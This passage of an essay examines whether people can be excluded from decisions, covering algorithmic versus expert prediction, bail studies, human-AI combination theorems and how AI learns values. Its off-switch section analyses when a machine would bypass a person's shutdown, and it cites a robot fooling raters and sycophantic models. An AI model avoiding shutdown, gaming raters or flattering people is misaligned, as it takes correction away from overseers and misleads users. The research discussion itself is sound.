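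"Almost by definition" is slightly too strong. The argument proves that some formula does at least as well as any expert with the same data, but not that the hospital has that formula. Past rates also have to hold in the future. Recht himself warns that statistical rules go out of date quickly, and that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. The finding that a sum of 21 points could keep up with psychiatrists is also empirical, because it depends on how well psychiatrists predict, and doesn't follow from a definition.

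Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, and they might also be needed to observe patients and record what they saw in a form that a formula could use. Both tasks looked safer from automation in 1954 than they do now that language models read medical notes and answer open-ended questions. Recht adds that somebody has to keep the formulas up to date, and that doctors and judges often consider benefits that the score leaves out. A patient cares more about the effect on her than about the average effect. This last point concerns which outcomes should count, so it can be right even if people don't improve the forecast.

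### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the standard example against formulas. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will expect him to stay at home. Meehl accepted that people notice such exceptions, but he wanted to know how often they are right when they think they have noticed one.

Suppose a machine makes yes/no predictions and is right in 90% of ordinary cases. A doctor overrides 50 of its predictions. Ten of these were wrong predictions about patients who were real exceptions, and the other 40 were about ordinary patients who struck her as unusual.

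| Overridden predictions | Number | Machine was right | Doctor is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real exceptions | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| False alarms | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 36 | 14 |

She overrides the machine 50 times, which gains 14 correct answers, four of them by luck, and loses 36. Overriding a yes/no prediction helps only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases she picks. With this machine, at least 23 of the 50 would have to be real exceptions. She may well believe her overrides help, because the ten patients she saved from the machine's mistakes are easy to remember.

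This count treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing a real exception does ten times as much harm as any other mistake, the same overrides prevent 104 units of harm and cause 36. So a doctor can be right to override the predictor even if most of her overrides are mistaken.

### Bail and hidden outcomes

Bail hearings are a good place to look for cases where a person knows something important that an algorithm doesn't, because the judge sees the defendant and the algorithm sees only a file. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju et al., 2018) estimated what would happen if judges followed an algorithm's forecasts of crime. In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number of people in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

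These are estimates because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge releases 80, and eight of them commit a crime, so an algorithm that learns from the released defendants will forecast a 10% crime rate for all 100. But the judge may have jailed the other 20 because of how they behaved in court. As with the hospital's missing outcomes, we can tell from the records only that the true rate lies between 8% and 28%.

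Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoid the problem because courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, so the researchers can use the lenient judges' records to see how some of the people whom a strict judge would have jailed behaved after release. This does not help with defendants whom every judge jails. Judges may also have aims other than reducing overall crime, such as preventing violent crime or reducing racial inequality, but in the simulations violent crime and racial disparities could fall too.

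*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges in a large American city who received an algorithm's advice and could reject it. It compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency is not mistaken for poor prediction. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random.

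The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Their experience and politics were similar to those of the other judges, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They also used the information in the file in much the same way, but differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographics such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after another defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

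So the second premise is false for a tenth of these judges, and the other nine-tenths made the predictions worse. A court could let only the good judges override the algorithm, but it would have to identify them, and it could not do so by age or experience. It is also unclear how long the good judges' advantage would last if the algorithm had information on mental health and money.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that randomly varied whether a judge received the recommendations of a pretrial risk score. The recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or a language model would have made them less accurate. This does not contradict Angelova and colleagues, because the risk score was a different one and the judge may have been one of the skilled minority.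 But it does mean that nobody should assume an algorithm is better than a judge without testing it in the court that will use it. That test is difficult because the data come from the same decision system that the researchers hope to improve (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*).

Someone who works with a machine every day may still not learn whether it is better than she is. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) mathematically models a person who supervises a machine's decisions, for example about biopsies. The doctor learns whether the machine was right only if she takes the biopsy, whatever the machine recommended. In the model, she may therefore hesitate forever, regularly overruling the machine without ever rejecting it completely, or she may come to believe that the machine is better when it is not. Real doctors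 get some feedback even when they decide against a biopsy, because a patient with a missed tumour often comes back, but this may take years.

### Trials of people, machines and both

Researchers use the term complementarity for cases where a person and a machine together make better decisions than either does alone. This standard is hard to meet because a doctor who improves with a machine's help may still do worse than the machine alone.

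In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. In most of them, people and AI together did no better than the better of the two alone, and on average they did worse. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. This suggests that human judgement may add less as machines improve, but the experiments used older systems, and many gave people little chance to contribute. In *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making to Investigate Human-ML Complementarity* (2022), Rastogi, Liu and colleagues criticise some studies for giving untrained online workers tasks meant for experts, and others for giving people no information the machine lacked. A doctor can see how ill a patient looks. She may also notice that a model is predicting the wrong thing, as when an American hospital tool used the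 cost of patients' care to measure how much care they needed, which put black patients at a disadvantage.

Newer medical trials have compared doctors, language models and the two together. In a trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues at Stanford published in late 2024, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In 2025 the same group reported a trial in which 92 doctors chose how to manage patients' care. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, to about the level of GPT-4 alone. Neither trial found that doctors and GPT-4 together did better than GPT-4 alone. However, the written cases contained everything the model needed, so the doctors had no chance to notice a relevant fact that it lacked.

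Patients may be worse than doctors at working with a model. In a 2025 trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford, about 1,300 members of the public imagined that they had the symptoms in a short medical story. When language models read the stories themselves, they named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 35% of the time, which was no better than people without them. The people using the models often left out important symptoms when they described the case.

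The models in all three trials are now obsolete. Better models will probably raise the scores of people who use them, but they will also make it harder for a person using the model to beat the model alone.

### Why combining forecasts can backfire

Part of the trouble comes from human weaknesses, such as excessive trust in machines. But *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that combining forecasts would be risky even for people without these weaknesses. The paper assumes that each forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as the forecasts imply. A forecast above 50% counts as predicting "worse", and one below 50% as predicting "stable".

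An invented example with 100 patients shows how two calibrated forecasters can go wrong together.

| Doctor's forecast | Machine's forecast | Patients | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 8 | 8 |
| 10% | 60% | 8 | 8 |
| 60% | 60% | 12 | 4 |
| 10% | 10% | 72 | 0 |

The doctor gave 20 patients a 60% chance of getting worse, and 12 of them did. She gave the other 80 a 10% chance, and eight of them did. Her forecasts are therefore perfectly calibrated, and so are the machine's. Each of them alone is right about 84 of the 100 patients.

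If the hospital averages the two forecasts, it gets 35% whenever they disagree, so it predicts "stable" and is wrong all 16 times. It is right about only 76 patients, fewer than either forecaster alone. Following whichever forecaster is more confident gives the same result, because 10% is further from 50% than 60% is.

Peng and colleagues call a method reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate forecaster, which is a weak requirement. They prove that any reliable fixed rule that uses only the forecasts must always follow the same forecaster, except when another one is completely certain. Being 95% sure is not enough, because the other 5% may be the cases in which the two disagree. In the table, a forecast of 10% is right nine times out of ten overall but wrong every time the other forecaster gives 60%.

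The exception suggests a sensible division of labour, in which the machine decides unless the doctor is certain it is wrong, for instance because the X-ray is another patient's. This is safe only if her certainty is always justified, and the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study presumably felt sure of some of their bad overrides.

The theorem concerns guarantees and does not imply that combinations usually fail. Peng and colleagues describe two ways to make them work. The first is to combine forecasts whose errors are independent. If three people are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. But doctors and machines may rely on the same symptoms and make the same mistakes, so their independence can't be assumed. The second is to learn from past cases in which both forecasts and the outcome are known. A hospital with the table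 above would see that patients get worse when the forecasts disagree and mostly stay stable when they agree. By predicting accordingly, it would be right about 96 of 100 such patients. The doctor's forecasts are then very useful, although she is no better than the machine and the usual ways of combining their forecasts would have reduced accuracy.

### Testing for information the machine lacks

Before a hospital combines its doctors' forecasts with a machine's, it can check whether the doctors' judgements add any information to the machine's predictions. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for this and applies it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide which of them to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, which guidelines recommend for some of these patients, adds up points for nine facts such as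 blood pressure and pulse. The table below compares the doctors' decisions with rules that admit everyone above a certain score. A patient "needed admission" if they required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

| Rule | Correct decisions | Share admitted of those who needed it | Share sent home of those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
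| Doctors | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The last rule gives the most correct decisions, but a hospital using it would send home 27% of the patients who needed admission, which few hospitals would accept. The rule with a threshold of 2 misses only slightly more of these patients than the doctors do and avoids many unnecessary admissions. On these figures, a hospital might conclude that it should base admissions on the score alone.

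Alur and colleagues then looked for pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts. Suppose a doctor admits one patient in such a pair and sends the other home, and only one of them turns out to have needed admission. If the doctor knows nothing beyond the nine facts, she is as likely to have admitted the wrong patient as the right one, so swapping her two decisions would help as often as it hurt. Among 1,000 identical pairs, swapping the decisions made the result worse in 42 and better in two. If chance alone decided, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in ten billion tries. The doctors therefore knew something relevant that the score leaves out, perhaps whether a patient was taking blood thinners.

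This is strong evidence that a forecaster can add useful information even when less accurate than a formula. No algorithm trained on the nine facts alone, however sophisticated, could replace what the doctors knew. But a modern model could read the whole medical record and might find the blood thinners there, or ask the patient about them. The test would have to be repeated against that model, and a doctor who passed it in 2018 might fail it now. The swap made a difference in only 44 of the 1,000 pairs, so the doctors' extra knowledge showed up in few decisions.

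*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) found that radiologists reading chest X-rays were about as accurate on average as eight algorithms from a public competition, but that their readings could still improve the algorithms' predictions. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, and might have added more if they had also had the patients' histories.

### Shared mistakes

Extra information helps most when two forecasters make different mistakes. If a doctor expects a patient to stay in intensive care two days too long and the machine expects two days too few, their average is exactly right. If both are two days too high, so is the average. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out what this means for somebody who does not know how good the machine is. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, and the machine's forecasts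 have at least some known minimum connection with the truth, she can always gain by giving them a little weight. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, she can be sure of a gain only when

γ < δ × *v*

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two errors that she considers possible, and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the machine's forecasts and the truth. (Covariance measures how strongly two quantities move together.) *v* is the share of the variation in her forecasts that is error. If δ is 0.5 and half of the variation in her forecasts is error, she can tolerate a γ of up to 0.25. If only a tenth is error, the limit drops to 0.05, so a good forecaster is less able to gain from a machine that shares her mistakes.

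Byun and Wilder ask when a person benefits from a machine's help. Their basic model treats the two alike, so one can swap the roles and ask when a machine benefits from a person's help, as the argument for excluding humans requires. The better the machine gets, the less a person can safely add, unless her mistakes differ from the machine's.

So far, people and GPT-5 models seem to make similar forecasting mistakes. Byun and Wilder found that the two groups' errors on questions from ForecastBench, the forecasting contest, had a correlation of 0.963, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. Some of this correlation comes from the yes/no format, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who gave it a low probability is wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned differently. On 43 social science experiments, where forecasters predicted the size of an effect,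 the correlation was only 0.216.

Byun and Wilder also tried to make the model err differently by changing its instructions. Only one of 12 attempts, an instruction to reason as a contrarian about the social science experiments, produced a negative correlation. The model's own forecasts got worse, but combining them with the human ones reduced the error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone. The most accurate model is therefore not always the most useful one to combine with human forecasts, and a company that trains its models only for accuracy may be making them less useful for this purpose.

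If the hospital knows how both forecasters' errors relate to the truth, almost any new information is useful and the strict condition no longer applies. To learn this, the hospital needs a record of cases with both forecasts and the outcome, as in Peng and colleagues' setting. That record goes out of date when the model changes, so a hospital that switches models every few months may never collect enough cases to learn when its doctors should overrule the model.

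## Whether goals and values can be learned from data

A hospital can check its forecasts against what later happened to each patient, but no record shows how good or bad those outcomes were. Somebody has to judge, for example, how much pain a slightly better chance of survival is worth. The third premise of the argument for full exclusion is that machines can learn to make such judgments too.

### Why better forecasts can make evaluation more valuable

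Agrawal and colleagues treat evaluating outcomes as work that takes a person time and may fail, whereas most of decision theory takes the scores of outcomes as given. Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank knew for certain whether the payment was fraudulent, it would only need to know that refusing is better for fraudulent payments and approving is better for honest ones. An uncertain bank also needs to know how much each mistake costs, which a forecast of fraud does not include. Suppose a fraud costs $500 and refusing an honest customer costs $20 in lost business. The bank should then refuse any payment with more than a 3.8% chance of being fraudulent. If offended customers often leave, so that a wrong refusal costs $100, the threshold rises to 16.7%.

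*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) uses a simpler model to show how forecasts change the value of this work. A person chooses between a safe action and a risky one, and may discover facts about the risky action by thinking. In an invented medical version, a drug works equally well for everyone with a certain tumour, while an operation suits only half of them. A successful operation has a hidden benefit for one patient in five, such as letting her stop a medicine that makes her miserable, and a hidden drawback for another one in five, such as numb fingers for a violinist.

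| Treatment | Tumour suits the operation | Tumour does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Operation, nothing hidden | 70 | 20 | 45 |
| Operation, hidden benefit | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Operation, hidden cost | 40 | 20 | 30 |

Without a forecast, the hospital gives everyone the drug. Asking patients what matters to them changes the treatment only when it reveals a hidden benefit. This gains five points for one patient in five, or an average of one point per patient. With a perfect forecast, the hospital operates whenever the tumour is suitable. Asking then changes the treatment only when it reveals a hidden cost, as it does for the violinist, who is 15 points better off with the drug. Patients like her make up one in five of the half with suitable tumours, so asking gains an average of 1.5 points per patient.

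The forecast has made evaluation more valuable, and has changed its purpose from finding reasons to take a risk to finding reasons not to. But if the drug scored 51 instead of 55, the forecast would reduce the value of evaluation from 1.8 points to 1.1. In this model, the forecast makes a person who is equally good at noticing benefits and costs more valuable only if the possible loss from the risky action is more than twice the possible gain.

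The more detailed model of Agrawal and colleagues has a similar limit. Without a forecast, someone who finds evaluation easy would work out the scores for both states in advance. A forecast leaves her only one to work out, so further improvements in her skill matter less than they would without it. If evaluation is too slow to be worth the delay, she takes the safe action whatever the forecast. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, a later paper by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, also concludes that whether tools for thinking make judgement more valuable depends on the tool.

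None of these models can refute the third premise, because they assume that only people can evaluate. Agrawal and colleagues thought this assumption was reasonable at the time because AI could not work out what people want, except in simple experiments in closed environments.

### Cases that recur

They also describe how a machine can take over evaluation. They think self-driving cars are possible because people can say fairly easily what a car should do in each situation, and the car can use prediction to identify the situation. They speculate that machines will handle the most common and the least predictable cases, while people handle those in between.

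Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a year with a certain complaint. For 700 of them, doctors have made the same choice so often that they can write it as a rule for a program to apply. Another 50 have illnesses that nobody can identify in time, so the hospital keeps them under observation, a default that a program can also apply. A doctor considers the remaining 250 individually. If a better model can identify the illness in 20 of the 50, the doctor has 20 more patients to consider. But her decisions also create a record from which the hospital can write more rules, so her share may shrink again.

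A preliminary draft, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2017), adds that somebody who has worked out a score can reuse it. It also suggests that an AI might learn scores without people by trying the risky action and seeing what happens. This works if the result is a number, such as profit. An AI that recommended the operation could record that the violinist survived with numb fingers, but she would have to tell it how bad that was.

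The 2018 paper describes how human corrections become training data. If doctors keep cancelling operations on musicians, a program can learn to stop recommending those operations. Agrawal and colleagues mention three obstacles. Some cases are too rare to learn from, some people refuse to share the necessary information, and employees who expect the machine to replace them have a reason to sabotage its training. These obstacles limit the supply of data, but they do not show that evaluation is impossible to learn.

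In a podcast interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb accepts that a machine with enough data can learn to predict judgement, and says people then "move up the stack" to broader questions. He adds that there may never be enough data, that tastes change, and that nobody sees what would have happened after a different choice. One of the hosts, Andrey Fradkin, replies that people have this last problem too, and Goldfarb agrees.

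Goldfarb's more basic point is that machines built to serve people will always need people to tell them what people want. This seems right, but supplying information is a smaller role than making decisions. The violinist could answer a questionnaire and have no say in what the hospital does with her answers. She would still have some influence, so she would not be fully excluded. But if the hospital stopped asking and relied on old answers forever, later patients would have no influence.

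People may also leave a decision to a machine even when their own evaluation would improve it. In the 2018 model, a supervisor judges each kind of case less well as she monitors more kinds. She therefore does best to concentrate on the kinds where her judgement matters most and follow the forecast for the rest, including some she would have decided better. If difficult cases become more common, she monitors fewer kinds. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a more complex environment may give machines authority over a wider range of decisions.

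### Choices, ratings and written principles

Inverse reinforcement learning, one of several methods programmers have developed for learning what people value, starts with people's choices and looks for a reward that would explain them. If drivers slow down near schools, the program infers that they care about not hitting children. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published algorithms for this in 2000, pointed out that a reward of zero for everything would explain any behaviour, because every action would then be equally good. The program therefore needs a further assumption, usually that people choose better options more often than worse ones.

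Another method uses ratings. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach the robot a backflip, although nobody had written a formula for a good backflip. The program gave each clip a score *r* and assumed that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

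If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. It is 73% if A scores one point more and 88% if A scores two points more. The program adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible, then trains the robot to earn high scores. OpenAI used the same method in 2022 to make its language models follow instructions, shortly before it released ChatGPT.

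Ratings show what people approve of when they see only part of what happened. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the raters. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that both people and models trained on human ratings sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a person's mistaken views to a correct one.

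Raters also disagree with each other. In OpenAI's 2022 work, two raters gave the same answer about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement is carelessness, but some comes from different values, which a single score has to combine somehow. Suppose raters rank three ways to assign the last intensive care bed: by chance of survival, by order of arrival, or by lottery. Sixty percent rank them in that order. The other 40% put order of arrival first, the lottery second and chance of survival last.

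| Rule | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| Order of arrival | 40% and 100% | 70% |
| Lottery | 40% and 0% | 20% |

If raters compare every pair of rules equally often, the formula gives the highest score to order of arrival, although most raters prefer chance of survival. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that learning from a mixed group of raters amounts to counting votes this way, a method called the Borda count. Some people would defend the method because it avoids chance of survival, the rule that 40% of raters like least, while others would let the majority decide. Nobody can tell from the ratings which is fairer, and a programmer who picks the formula has chosen between them, perhaps without noticing.

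Training a model with written principles requires far fewer human ratings. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles. It then uses the principles to judge pairs of answers, and these judgements replace many of the human ratings. The principles have to be short enough for people to write, so they leave gaps and sometimes conflict. A much longer constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 has a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains reasons and leaves the model to weigh them. People still wrote the document, but the model does much of the evaluation in each case.

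An organisation that buys such a model also gets its supplier's values. Goldfarb advises firms to decide what results they want before they talk to suppliers, who will otherwise persuade them to want whatever the product delivers. He describes a manager at a large healthcare organisation who used to build AI tools and now hears from at least 20 would-be suppliers a week and picks one or two of them. According to Justified Posteriors, the manager's main advantage is that he knows which decisions his colleagues will not give up. Goldfarb thinks an AI could learn this in principle but is still far from doing so.

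There is good evidence that machines can predict people's choices. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model they had further trained on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' models in almost every experiment. But Centaur predicts what people choose, including their mistakes. A hospital that wants to learn from its doctors' past choices has to know which ones were mistakes, such as those made because a doctor was tired, to avoid copying them.

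### What behaviour leaves open

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in a 2018 paper that behaviour alone cannot reveal this. They divide a person into a goal *R*, which scores outcomes, and a planner *p*, which turns the goal into behaviour π:

*p*(*R*) = π

Suppose a doctor always admits patients with low oxygen. An observer sees only her policy, π, and has to work out both her reward function, *R*, and her planner, *p*, which includes all her habits, biases and lapses. At least three explanations fit everything she does.

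| Her goal | How she chooses | What a competent machine with that goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| These patients should live | Picks the best action for her goal | Admit them |
| These patients should die | Picks the worst action for her goal | Turn them away |
| None | Follows a fixed habit | Anything, since all outcomes score the same |

The second explanation always works if the first does. Let −*p* be a planner that reverses any goal before applying *p*. If it receives the reversed goal −*R*, the two reversals cancel out:

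(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

In Goodman's riddle, miners who examine new emeralds in 2030 will find out whether "green" or "grue" was right. This problem is worse in that respect, because the three explanations of the doctor agree about everything she will ever do. Even a film of her whole life would not show which explanation is true, so this is an identification problem.

Occam's razor does not help either. The second explanation is longer than the first only by the few words needed to say "reverse" twice. The third may be shorter than the true one. Any full explanation of the doctor must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. "She does this out of habit" adds almost nothing to the description. The true explanation has to include both what she values and where she goes wrong, which makes it longer. AIXI, the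 ideal learner described earlier, avoids the problem only because it receives its goal as a number.

Nobody believes that doctors want their patients to die but keep failing to kill them, because people share assumptions about each other that rule this out. They acquire these assumptions early. The 18-month-olds in a 2006 experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello assumed that somebody who reaches for a thing wants it. When an adult dropped an object and tried and failed to reach it, most of them handed it back at least once, but they rarely did so when he had thrown it down on purpose.

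Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, and a machine can have them too. Language models learn from many texts in which people explain their aims, regret mistakes and complain when they fail. The theorem still applies, because writing is also behaviour, and a reader must assume that writers mostly mean what they say. A model that makes this assumption can reject the reversed goal as easily as a person can. The theorem therefore shows that machines need premises which are not in the data, as all inductive learners do, but not that they are unable to learn values.

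Shared assumptions help less where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Many more employees save for a pension when their employer enrols them automatically, with the option to opt out, than when they have to sign up. Perhaps they want to save but forget to sign up, or perhaps they don't want to save but forget to opt out. A patient who refuses surgery out of fear may be misjudging the risk, or she may care more about avoiding an operation than her doctor would. A doctor who knows her well can ask her, and so can a machine, but if she is unsure herself, neither can infer the answer from her past behaviour.

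In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues used simulated people in simple grid worlds to test whether a program could learn people's biases from data along with their goals. Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the program's learned model of how people plan was so inexact that it lost more accuracy than it gained from learning the bias. They recommended combining learning from data with what psychologists already know. Today's models imitate people much better, which removes some of the inexactness but not the need for an assumption about people's biases.

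### The off-switch game

Designers might be able to keep people in control of a machine by using its uncertainty about what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley proposed this in 2017 with a model called the off-switch game. The machine in the game is designed to do what is best for a person, but it doesn't have exact information about what that is. It can act at once, do nothing, or announce its plan and let the person stop it.

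Suppose an action is worth +10 to her with probability *p* and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine defers, the person allows good actions and stops bad ones, except that she gets it wrong with probability *e*. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

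10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10(*p* − *e*)

This is more than 20*p* − 10 only if *e* is below 1 − *p*.

| *p* | Acting at once | Deferring, person never errs | Deferring, person errs 20% of the time | Errors at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 1% |

A person who never errs is always worth consulting, but her contribution falls from 4 points at *p* = 0.6 to 0.1 at *p* = 0.99. Consulting a person who errs 20% of the time helps in the first row and does harm in the last two. (If *p* is below 0.5, the machine's alternative is to do nothing, and deferring is better as long as *e* is below *p*.) The machine has a reason to defer only because it is uncertain, so this reason weakens as it learns more about what people want, and successful preference learning would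 eventually remove it.

When a mistake would do more harm, a machine has reason to defer to a person even when it is more confident. Suppose a bad action has a value of −100 instead of −10, and the machine is 95% sure that its action is good (*p* = 0.95). Acting at once is then worth 4.5, while deferring to a person who errs 20% of the time is worth 6.6. Deferring remains better until the person's error rate reaches about 34%. This supports letting people veto actions that carry a small risk of disaster, even if they are fairly poor judges.

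The calculation also relies on the machine's estimate of *p*. Suppose the machine estimates 0.95, but such actions are good only 60% of the time and the person errs 20% of the time. With the original payoffs, the machine calculates that acting is worth 9 and deferring 7.5, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 2 and deferring 4. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that mistakes in a machine's assumptions about human goals can lead it to ignore an order to shut down. In this game, the machine has no incentive to leave its off switch alone when it is confidently wrong, which is when the switch matters most.

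Even perfect assumptions and a perfectly rational person do not always ensure that a machine will defer to her. In the original game, the person knows whether the action is good for her. In 2024, Andrew Garber and colleagues studied a version in which each side has information that the other lacks. They found that a machine trying to help may then do best by sometimes avoiding the switch, because the person would stop good actions for lack of information. Letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can even make the machine defer less often.

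The off-switch game therefore gives good reason to consult people while machines are uncertain about human values, but little reason to do so forever. Engineers can build a switch that works whatever the machine calculates, but they need a different justification for it, such as doubt about the machine's estimates or a belief that only people can legitimately make certain decisions.

### Whether judgement needs a stake in the world

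In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith gives a deeper reason to doubt the third premise. He distinguishes reckoning, the skilled processing of representations, from judgement. Computers are superb at reckoning. He argues that judgement also requires a commitment to the world that the representations describe, so whoever is judging must care whether the representations are true. Smith builds on the philosopher John Haugeland, who thought the trouble with AI was that computers "don't give a damn".

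Suppose a patient's record lists her as stable, but she is grey and sweating. A doctor with judgement in Smith's sense abandons the label, because the doctor cares about the patient. A program that processes the record has no patient to care about, only the word "stable" and other words or numbers. Smith thought that neither the machine learning of his time nor the proposals for improving it were leading to judgement, but he did not claim that no machine could ever have it.

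If this concern leads doctors to check doubtful records more often, a hospital can plant errors in test records and count how many a doctor and a machine each find. A machine that found more would be better at this part of the job, whether or not anything mattered to it. If the concern doesn't change what anyone decides, it gives no reason to think good decisions require people, though it may still be a reason to want a person to make them.

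Concern can also make decisions worse. Surgeons usually avoid operating on their own relatives because they care too much to stay calm. In Angelova and colleagues' study, some judges jailed low-risk defendants after somebody else was arrested for a violent crime, and those judges probably cared a great deal about what might happen. The patient also has the largest stake in her treatment, while her doctor's stake is mostly indirect, so if having a stake qualified people to decide, doctors would not be especially well qualified.

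Smith's defenders can reasonably reply to the proposed test that a system that has learned to pass tests will look for errors where the tests reward it, and may not look anywhere else. The robot hand that hovered in front of the camera, for example, had learned to satisfy the raters, and nothing in its training depended on the object itself. But hospital staff who work towards official targets sometimes do the same, although they have a stake in the world. Smith has identified a real weakness of learning from ratings. It is still unclear whether fixing it requires a machine that cares or just better checks against what actually happened.

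### Values that people form by deciding

All methods of preference learning assume that people have values before they are asked about them. Some philosophers and psychologists doubt this because they think people form their values partly by making decisions. If they are right, a machine has no complete set of values to learn beforehand.

In 1961, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a town that bans vehicles from its park to keep it quiet. A child then arrives with an electric toy car. The council was thinking of cars and buses when it made the rule, and never considered whether children's enjoyment of such toys was worth some loss of quiet, so its records do not contain an answer. Hart argued that officials have to choose between the two interests, and that their choice makes the town's original aim more definite.

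Ruth Chang, another philosopher, makes a similar claim about personal choices. Someone choosing between careers in law and philosophy may find that neither is better but that they aren't equally good either, since a slightly higher salary in law would not settle the choice. Chang says that such options are "on a par", and that a person can create a new reason for one by committing to it. L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences, such as having a first child, change what people care about so much that they can't know in advance how much they will value the result.

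Experiments suggest that people's preferences are not entirely fixed. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people a likely small prize or an unlikely large one. Many chose the likely prize but demanded a higher price to sell the unlikely one, so their order of preference depended on how they were asked. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed some of them the rejected photograph as if they had chosen it. Most did not notice and even explained their supposed choice. In a study published in 2014, participants deceived in this way became more likely to choose the rejected face when they saw the pair again, apparently because believing they had chosen it changed what they liked.

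These results suggest that people construct some preferences on the spot, but a machine may still be able to predict what they will construct. The reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found are regular enough for psychologists to produce them at will. A program might even forecast that the council will allow the toy car. Chang could reply that predicting a commitment is different from making one. Until the person makes up her mind, she has no reason of this kind for either career, so a machine that enrolled her in law school would have acted on a reason that did not yet exist. This reply is convincing for choices about how to live, but less so for choices about small prizes and photographs of strangers, where few people would mind if a machine chose for them.

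The argument also covers only a small share of decisions. A bank that has worked out the cost of fraud does not form new values with each card payment, and a hospital board that has settled its admission rule can let software apply it to ordinary cases. The argument applies when an unforeseen case raises a question the rule did not settle, as with the toy car. A machine could recognise such cases and refer them to the board if it can distinguish questions the board has not decided from questions whose answers the machine has not yet learned, though past behaviour may look the same in both cases.

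The experiments also raise a problem for learning values from future data. If choosing shapes what people want, so does having a machine choose for them. Suppose software sorts a hospital's admissions for 20 years. The new records will contain its choices instead of the doctors', and younger doctors will have learned from the software what a reasonable admission looks like. If the hospital then asks them whether the software's values are correct, they may well say yes because they learned those values from it.

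## Whether some decisions must be made by a person

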